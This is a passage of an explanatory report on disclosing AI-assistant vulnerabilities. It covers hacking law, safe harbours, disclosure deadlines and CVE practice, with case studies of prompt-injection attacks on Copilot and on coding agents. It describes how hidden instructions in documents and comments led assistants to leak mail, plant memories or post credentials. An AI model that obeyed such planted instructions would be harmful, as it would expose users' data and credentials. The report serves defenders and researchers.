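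The rules are ambiguous about suppliers' software. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of February 2025 excluded systems that third parties owned, operated or controlled, including its service providers. The bounty rules of May 2026 do not state this exclusion. They permit testing of "Anthropic's systems", which could include a sales database that Anthropic controls but rents from a supplier. A company can avoid this ambiguity by listing the rented services that researchers may test, once each supplier has agreed.

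### The law on good-faith research

Anthropic's complaint also matters legally, because hacking laws depend on authorisation. The main US law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding one's authorised access. It also lets companies sue.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the second part narrowly. A police officer had looked up a licence plate in a database for money. The court held that he had not broken the CFAA, because he was entitled to use the database, even if not for that purpose. The ruling does not help an intruder in a stolen mailbox, who was never entitled to use the mailbox.

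It is less clear how the law applies to indirect prompt injection, because the outsider only sends an email and the employee's assistant fetches the document. A court could decide that the sender accessed the document through someone else's program, or that the sender only supplied text. Researchers cannot safely rely on the second reading, particularly if they test on a company that has not agreed to it.

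In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the CFAA for good-faith security research. The department defines this as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to make that kind of system or its users safer. Someone who looks for a flaw in order to extort the system's owner does not qualify. An outsider who ran Barracuda's whole chain on a real company would also struggle to qualify, because it is hard to argue that taking over an executive's account and redirecting a payment avoids harm.

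This policy guides prosecutors but does not change the law. It gives a defendant no right to rely on it in court, does not bind state prosecutors and does not stop a company from suing. A researcher therefore still needs the company's own promise.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 gives researchers less legal protection. Section 1 makes it an offence to try to access a program or data knowing that the access is unauthorised. The Act as passed has no defence for research in the public interest. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a legal defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities within certain limits. Until one is in force, researchers in Britain depend on consent from whoever controls the system.

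AI agents complicate both laws, because what a person intended or knew matters under both. An agent may move from a permitted system into a forbidden one while its operator is asleep, as Anthropic's models did when they attacked real companies during tests. The operator might not have intended that access, but this defence would be much weaker if they saw it in the logs and let the agent continue.

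### What a company's promise cannot cover

A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. Anthropic promises this to anyone who, "in our sole determination", makes a good-faith effort to follow its policy. Reports must be unconditional, so a researcher who demands payment before explaining a flaw loses the protection. Because Anthropic alone decides who qualifies, it can protect honest researchers who make a small mistake, but it can also withdraw protection from someone it is in dispute with. A complaint that a researcher broke the rules could therefore expose them to legal action as well as damage their reputation.

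Anthropic promises not to sue but doesn't state that it authorises the research. HackerOne's standard safe harbour, which companies can choose to adopt, does state that the research is authorised. The difference could matter in a prosecution, because a prosecutor is not bound by Anthropic's promise but would find it hard to prove unauthorised access if the owner had authorised it in writing.

In January 2026 HackerOne added a safe harbour for AI research. Ordinary terms for security research may not fit a test that consists only of typing to a model, and a company's terms of use may forbid attempts to get around its safeguards. Companies that adopt the new text declare good-faith AI research authorised, exempt it from conflicting terms of use and agree to support the researcher if someone else brings a claim. The exemption is useful even with a company that would never sue, because breaching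 its terms of use could get a researcher's account closed during a test.

None of these promises covers systems that belong to someone else. HackerOne limits its AI text to systems the adopting company owns or controls. OpenAI tells researchers to obey other companies' terms when they test connections made through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking models to outside tools and data. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic likewise told researchers to follow the disclosure rules of whoever runs the system.

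When an assistant answers a single question, it can access systems belonging to several owners without the researcher noticing. The researcher therefore has to exclude every connector whose owner hasn't agreed to the test, as a control team would, and can replace it with a mock connector that holds made-up data.

The company also cannot waive other people's rights under privacy law, which may apply if a test exposes an employee's salary or a customer's address. Anthropic makes its safe harbour subject to its own legal obligations, so a researcher who collects such data could face an investigation even if Anthropic welcomes the report.

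## How are findings disclosed to vendors and the public?

A red team that has stayed within its authorised scope still has to decide whom to tell about its findings. One attack chain usually produces several findings, and different people can act on each one.

| Finding | Example | Who can act | Where the report goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw in the product | A stranger's email makes the assistant send data out of the company | The vendor | The vendor's security team, and later the public |
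| A bad setting | Every employee can open a folder of passwords | The customer's administrator | The customer |
| A weak business process | Finance accepts new bank details by email | The head of finance | The customer's management |
| Misuse of intended behaviour | An intruder asks a stolen account's assistant to summarise the mail | The customer, by watching sign-ins and assistant logs | The customer, and perhaps the vendor as a suggestion for the product |

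CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, helps researchers and vendors handle vulnerabilities. Its *Why We Wrote This Guide* lists two remedies for a vulnerability, patching the code or changing a configuration. Neither helps a company whose finance team trusts email. A red team that finds this weakness has to tell someone with authority over payments, who may never read a security report.

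Researchers and vendors often disagree about whether a finding is a flaw in the assistant or a misuse of behaviour the vendor intended. Vendors fix flaws and announce them, but they may cover intended behaviour with only a paragraph in the documentation.

A hired red team may not be free to publish its findings. Mindgard, a company that tests AI systems, excludes customer work from its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* and follows the terms of each contract instead. If a contract forbids all disclosure and the team finds a flaw in Copilot, it cannot tell Microsoft until the client agrees, and other companies that use Copilot stay exposed in the meantime.

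The client and the red team can agree on disclosure terms before the exercise. The contract could let the team report product flaws to the vendor without naming the client. The team would then reproduce each flaw in a test tenant with invented data, so that the report contained no client information. The client's insecure settings and weak processes can stay confidential, since no other company needs to know about them.

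### How long a vendor gets

In coordinated disclosure, the researcher tells the vendor about the flaw first, and the two agree on when to publish. Without a deadline, the vendor could put off the fix indefinitely, but if the deadline is too short, attackers learn about the flaw while they can still exploit it.

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets publication at 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix requires a change to a technical standard. It admits that 45 days can be "a pretty tough deadline for a large organization". It also publishes statements from vendors who disagree with its assessment.

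Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has a *90+30 policy* that gives a vendor 90 days to release a patch. If the vendor meets the deadline, Project Zero waits another 30 days for users to install the patch before it publishes the details. A vendor that needs slightly longer can ask for up to 14 extra days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor has seven days instead of 90.

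In July 2025 Google Project Zero began a trial in which it publishes the vendor's name, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw (Willis, 2025). The trial was still running in November 2026. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists a flaw reported to Apple on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

Deadlines help only if the vendor accepts reports. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 vendors and found that 36% offered no way to report a vulnerability. Only 18% explicitly mentioned risks related to AI, so a researcher who finds a prompt injection may not know whether the vendor accepts such reports. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) says researchers have no safe and reliable system for reporting jailbreaks.

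### CVE-2026-24299 from report to publication

Security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a set of Copilot flaws to Microsoft in late 2025 and later published the dates. *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, on his site Embrace The Red, describes an attack in which a victim opened a Word document shared by the attacker and typed a greeting to Copilot. The document contained hidden instructions, and Copilot used the victim's permission to read mail to find a particular email. It then displayed a preview that could load outside material, and the request for that material carried the email's contents to Rehberger's server.

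Rehberger sent Microsoft the first report on 16 October 2025, and Microsoft confirmed on 12 November that it could reproduce the attack. By then Rehberger had noticed that Copilot's protection varied with the application it ran in. A week after the confirmation, Rehberger sent Microsoft a more serious version of the attack, which planted an instruction in Copilot's memory telling it to leak passwords from later conversations. A severity rating fixed on the day of the first report would have covered only the weaker attack.

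Microsoft paid a bounty on 17 December and marked the main flaw as fixed on 5 March 2026, 140 days after the first report. Rehberger waited for the fix before publishing, although CERT/CC's deadline would have passed on 30 November and Project Zero's on 14 January. Publishing in January might have hurried Microsoft, but customers couldn't have patched Copilot themselves, so they would have had to restrict it or accept the risk.

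Microsoft published the identifier on 19 March. The CVE Program's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) describes the flaw in one sentence, as a command injection that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. The record contains nothing about shared documents, memory or the affected applications. An administrator would have needed Rehberger's account to learn how such an attack might reach the company.

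The record gives the flaw a CVSS score of 5.3 out of 10. Microsoft rated the attack's complexity as high. With low complexity and the other ratings unchanged, the score would have been 6.5.

### Identifiers for services that customers cannot patch

CVEs suit software that customers install. A scanner checks which version a computer runs and warns the owner if that version has a known flaw. Copilot's customers have no version to check, because Microsoft runs the service and updates it for everyone.

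For some years, the CVE rules restricted identifiers for cloud services. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) explains that a rule added in 2019 allowed an identifier if customers or other companies had to act to resolve the flaw. Microsoft changed its practice with *Toward greater transparency* (2024), promising CVEs for critical cloud flaws whether or not customers needed to act (TechBriefly, 2025). The current CVE rules also forbid refusing an identifier solely because a product is a cloud service or uses AI.

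An identifier for a hosted service can tell customers that they were exposed and so have reason to look for signs of an attack, but they need to know when the flaw existed. CIRCL, a Luxembourg security centre, reproduces in its vulnerability database a November 2026 record from Amazon's cloud company AWS about a flaw in Kiro Web, a hosted coding agent. AWS states that the flaw affected the service before 30 October 2026 and names some of the models that made the attack possible. By contrast, Microsoft's record for CVE-2026-24299 has only a dash where the version should be and gives no dates of exposure.

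The two companies also classified their flaws differently. AWS used a category for unsafe input to language models as well as one for command injection, while Microsoft used only command injection. A search of the CVE list for the language-model category would therefore miss Rehberger's flaw.

Microsoft's advisories can also reassure customers too much. For another Copilot flaw, CVE-2026-24301, Microsoft states that the vulnerability "requires no customer action to resolve". The same statement about an attack like Rehberger's could mislead customers, because a server-side fix may leave a planted memory in place. Rehberger also found in Microsoft's April 2026 documentation that the audit log does not record changes to Copilot's memory. An advisory for a flaw that lets attackers plant memories should therefore tell customers to inspect their saved memories.

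### What is harder with an assistant

A vendor normally wants to see an attack work before starting on a fix. If an injection succeeds 15% of the time, a vendor that tries it three times has a 61% chance of seeing every try fail (0.85³). It would need 19 tries for a 95% chance of at least one success. A researcher can prevent a mistaken rejection by reporting the number of tries and successes and including a recording of a run that worked.

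Vendors can respond quickly even when an attack is unreliable. Burges Salmon, a law firm, describes how CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, combined ordinary software flaws with an injection to take control of ChatGPT Agent sessions. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day.

Hosted assistants also change while a report is open. Rehberger found a way to make the consumer Copilot in Microsoft's Edge browser leak a user's saved memories. When Rehberger tried the attack again a few weeks before presenting the work, Copilot consistently blocked the document that carried it. Microsoft said it had reproduced the attack a few months earlier but no longer could. Rehberger suspects that Microsoft had added filters, which would stop that document without removing the weakness.

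Such changes make attack chains especially hard to document, because all the steps have to work at the same time. Rehberger was not sure whether the memory flaw in the consumer Copilot still existed by the time the way to send data out appeared. A report that combines steps tested in different months should therefore say when each step was tested.

When an attack chain involves several vendors, each can reasonably regard part of the problem as another's. The flaw in Kiro Web depended on both AWS's service and the use of certain models, including DeepSeek v3.2, which AWS did not develop. AWS fixed the flaw in its service. CERT/CC can help in such cases by sharing information before publication with vendors who could contribute to a solution, often including some whose products are not vulnerable. It can also assign the CVE when it is unclear which vendor should.

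A fix may also stop only the reported attack. Måløy's worm in Copilot for Word worked again with new wording after Microsoft blocked the original. Varonis had a similar experience with links that carry instructions for Copilot, which its researchers first used against the consumer version in the Reprompt attack. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) records their surprise that the technique also worked in the business version, which was supposed to have stronger protection. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that Varonis' CoSnitch attack, which Microsoft patched in August, also used a crafted link. Researchers should therefore ask what the vendor changed and test variations of the attack before they call a flaw fixed.

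### Aonan Guan's bounties without advisories

The security engineer Aonan Guan found that outsiders could steal credentials through AI agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and review code. The agents could run commands and held credentials that a project's owners had given them. They also read proposed changes and comments, which anyone may be able to submit to a public project. Guan planted instructions in such text, and the agents found the credentials and posted them where Guan could read them.

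SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that all three companies confirmed the findings. Anthropic paid $100, Google $1,337 and GitHub $500. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that none of them published an advisory or assigned a CVE. Projects still using an older version of one of these tools might never learn that it was vulnerable, because their scanners would have no advisory or CVE to check against.

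Guan quotes the vendors' reasons in a post reproduced as ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026). Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 but said that its tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Anthropic blocked the command Guan had used and added security advice to its documentation. GitHub first closed the report, saying that the problem was a known issue without significant risk and that it could not reproduce it. Guan replied with evidence from GitHub's own program that the program was designed to prevent this kind of theft. GitHub then reopened the report, paid, and described the problem as an "architectural limitation" that it was exploring ways to restrict.

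Part of the risk comes from a setting that project owners control, which also supports the vendors' position. By default, GitHub does not give a project's credentials to tasks started by a change from an outsider's copy of the project, but some owners override that default.

But Anthropic's explanation is an argument for an advisory, because users need to know if a tool is unsafe with text from strangers. They could have updated the tool or given it fewer permissions, so in that respect a CVE would have been more useful here than for Copilot, where Microsoft had already changed the service for everyone. The Next Web suggests that vendors hesitate because injection arises from how models behave and the available remedies are only partial. But a partial remedy gives users even more reason to check how much access they have granted.

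Practice on CVE identifiers is uneven even at GitHub. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* lists an August 2025 injection flaw in GitHub Copilot that did receive one, CVE-2025-53773. Minutes of the CVE Board, which oversees the identifiers, mention a draft guide to when flaws in AI products should get one. The group drafting it stressed that most such problems arise in the applications built around models. Guan's findings fit that description, since the agents had more tools and credentials than their tasks required.

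A finding can get a CVE identifier without the vendor's agreement. The CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules* list researchers, bug bounty providers and coordinators among the organisations that can assign identifiers. CERT/CC will assign one in a case it coordinates if the vendor declines. MITRE accepts requests from researchers when a vendor that can't assign its own CVEs won't request one. These routes take extra work, and CERT/CC may decline a case.

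Guan told SecurityWeek that the fixes did not solve the underlying problem. Google had added warnings to its agent's standing instructions, and Anthropic had blocked one command but had not limited its agent to the tools it needed. Guan did not try a full attack on Anthropic's repaired version, so the claim that one would still work is an inference from the tool's design. The inference is reasonable because the agent still read strangers' text with broad permissions.

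### Varonis' SearchLeak and the argument over its score

Microsoft could repair the whole chain behind SearchLeak, the attack in which one click made Copilot search a victim's mail and files, because every weakness was in its own products. Varonis had combined three: Copilot treated search text in the link as instructions, the browser requested an image before a safety step had finished, and Microsoft's search engine Bing passed the request to an outside server. The search relied on the victim's own permission to read the data.

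The Next Web reports that Microsoft assigned CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June 2026 and rated the flaw critical. Varonis published its account, including the text of the attack, on 15 June. Project Zero normally waits much longer, 30 days after a patch, to give users time to install it, but nobody had to install this one.

Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* reports two severity scores for the flaw. Microsoft gave it a CVSS score of 6.5, which counted the victim's click, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, on the assessment that no user interaction was needed. In CVSS 3.1, requiring a click accounts for exactly this difference. Varonis' own account has the victim click a link, so Microsoft's score fits the attack better.

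Microsoft's "critical" label comes from a different scale than the 6.5 score. Microsoft's classification for AI systems would suggest a lower label for a theft that needs a click. Varonis quotes the label but not the score. Its article ends with an invitation to book a demonstration, so Varonis has an interest in a severe rating.

### Barracuda's chain without a flaw

Barracuda's exercise revealed no comparable flaw for Microsoft to patch, so an identifier would have been useless. Barracuda writes that the attack is "not fundamentally new" and applies equally to other assistants.

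Barracuda therefore had little reason to observe a deadline before publishing. It could still have asked Microsoft to change the product, for example by making users prove their identity again before Copilot alters mail settings. Its report mentions no such request and no response from Microsoft, so readers don't know whether Microsoft considers the current behaviour acceptable.

The report is most useful to a customer who can change the sign-in method or the rules for payments. Someone who mistakes it for a vulnerability report might wait for an update that isn't coming.

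### How much detail to publish

Defenders want enough information to test their own systems, but the same information can help an attacker. Researchers can choose among several levels of detail.

| What the researcher publishes | What defenders can do with it | What attackers gain |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor, product and deadline | Prepare for an update | Little more than a place to look |
| The effect, the permissions used and the conditions | Judge whether their company is exposed | An idea worth trying |
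| How the attack works and what traces it leaves | Search old logs and check similar products | Enough for a skilled person to rebuild it |
| The working text or code | Repeat the attack exactly | An example to copy and adapt |

Project Zero at first publishes only the vendor, product and dates. iTnews' *Google's Project Zero to make faster vulnerability announcements* reports that Project Zero withholds technical details and working code until the deadline for a fix has expired. CERT/CC argues that keeping flaws quiet is also dangerous, because without a responsible way to publish, people who find flaws often feel they have no choice but to make them public to force the vendor to act.

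A clear explanation of an attack on an assistant can help attackers almost as much as the working example. Someone who understands why conventional software fails may still need days to write code that exploits it, but an injection is written in ordinary language, and a capable person can try dozens of versions in an afternoon. Withholding the exact words therefore delays attackers less than withholding code does, although it does stop people who would only copy and paste. Barracuda's questions to Copilot are an extreme case, because any employee might ask for a summary of recent invoices.

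After a vendor repairs a hosted service, customers can still use the working attack text to check whether the flaw has returned or whether another company's assistant has the same weakness, though not to find an unpatched copy. Attackers can run the same checks, so one vendor's patch doesn't make full publication safe if the attack works on several products.

Guan faced this problem when publishing working examples in April 2026, about six months after Guan's report to Anthropic. Guan believed the same kind of attack would work on many other agents. The examples helped anyone who wanted to copy them, but also gave project owners a warning that the three vendors had not issued. Måløy instead described the Word worm while it still worked, but withheld its text.

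A red team can often publish a harmless version of the attack instead. For example, a planted instruction could make the assistant add an invented word to its answer. A company could use this to test whether its assistant follows instructions in strangers' text, without receiving an example that steals data. The harmless version would not show whether data could leave the company, so the team should privately give the affected vendors the complete attack.

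Disclosures should describe the traces an attack leaves, even when they withhold the attack text. Varonis advised security teams to look for Copilot search links that contained encoded instructions. A company could use that advice to search records from before the patch, which a notice that "no action is needed" would not have prompted it to do.

### Barracuda's wording and the headlines

Barracuda called its exercise a "controlled proof-of-concept" at the top of its report and claimed in the headline only that AI-enabled accounts "could become" an insider threat. But in the rest of the report, it almost always calls its own staff "attackers" and describes the payment as though a real finance department had made it, so a reader who starts in the middle could mistake the exercise for a real crime.

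Some headlines went further and made the exercise sound like a real crime. Eftsure's *A hacked inbox's own AI assistant helped steal $247,500* seems to report a theft, although the article soon explains that this was a controlled test. ThreatCluster's *Microsoft Copilot Accounts Compromised for CEO Impersonation and Fraud* (2026) lists "$247,500 stolen" as an example of significant financial theft before it mentions the proof of concept. Nobody outside the exercise is known to have lost any money.

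Cyber Security News' *Hackers Can Weaponize Microsoft Copilot to Hijack CEO Accounts* (2026) describes a possibility, but wrongly credits Copilot with taking over the chief executive's account, which the team did with a fake sign-in page. IDM made clear that this was a test by putting "Controlled Test" in its headline, and Underhill said in the opening sentence that Barracuda had released a proof of concept.

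These differences can also affect collections of incidents, because the people who compile them often work from press reports, and some now use AI to write the entries. The OECD's incident monitor, for instance, marks its summary of Varonis' August finding as AI-generated. A payment invented for a test could be recorded as a real loss. Researchers can't choose other people's headlines, but they can write "in a test" in their own title and repeat it beside any sum of money.

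### What a public report should state

A report on an exercise with an AI assistant should give readers the following information, leaving out only what would identify a client or help an attacker more than a defender:

- Whether the events were a real attack, an exercise on live systems or a demonstration with invented data, and which of the people involved knew about it.
- The starting access, how the red team obtained it and everything it already allowed the team to read or do.
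- What each step achieved, which permission it relied on, and whether the assistant, a tester or an employee carried it out. The report should mark any step that the control team granted.
- The product, edition and application, the model version if the vendor reveals it, and the dates of the tests.
- The licences and settings the attack needed, including any that differed from the default and any protection that was switched off.
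- Everything the victim had to do, even if the attack qualifies as "zero-click".
- The number of runs and successes, how many different attack texts the team tried, and whether the count includes abandoned attempts.
- How the same steps went without the assistant, or a plain statement that nobody tested this.
- What the defenders noticed, when they noticed it and which steps appeared in the logs.
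- Who can act on each finding, and what customers should check now, such as saved memories that a fix may have left behind.
- When the vendor received the report, what it replied and changed, and whether the team tested variations after the fix. If the vendor disagrees that a flaw exists, the report should give its reasons in its own words.
- Any CVE, with each severity rating and the name of the organisation and scale behind it.
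- What the authors have withheld and why.
- Who paid for the work, what the authors sell, and whether they tested any product they recommend against the same attack.
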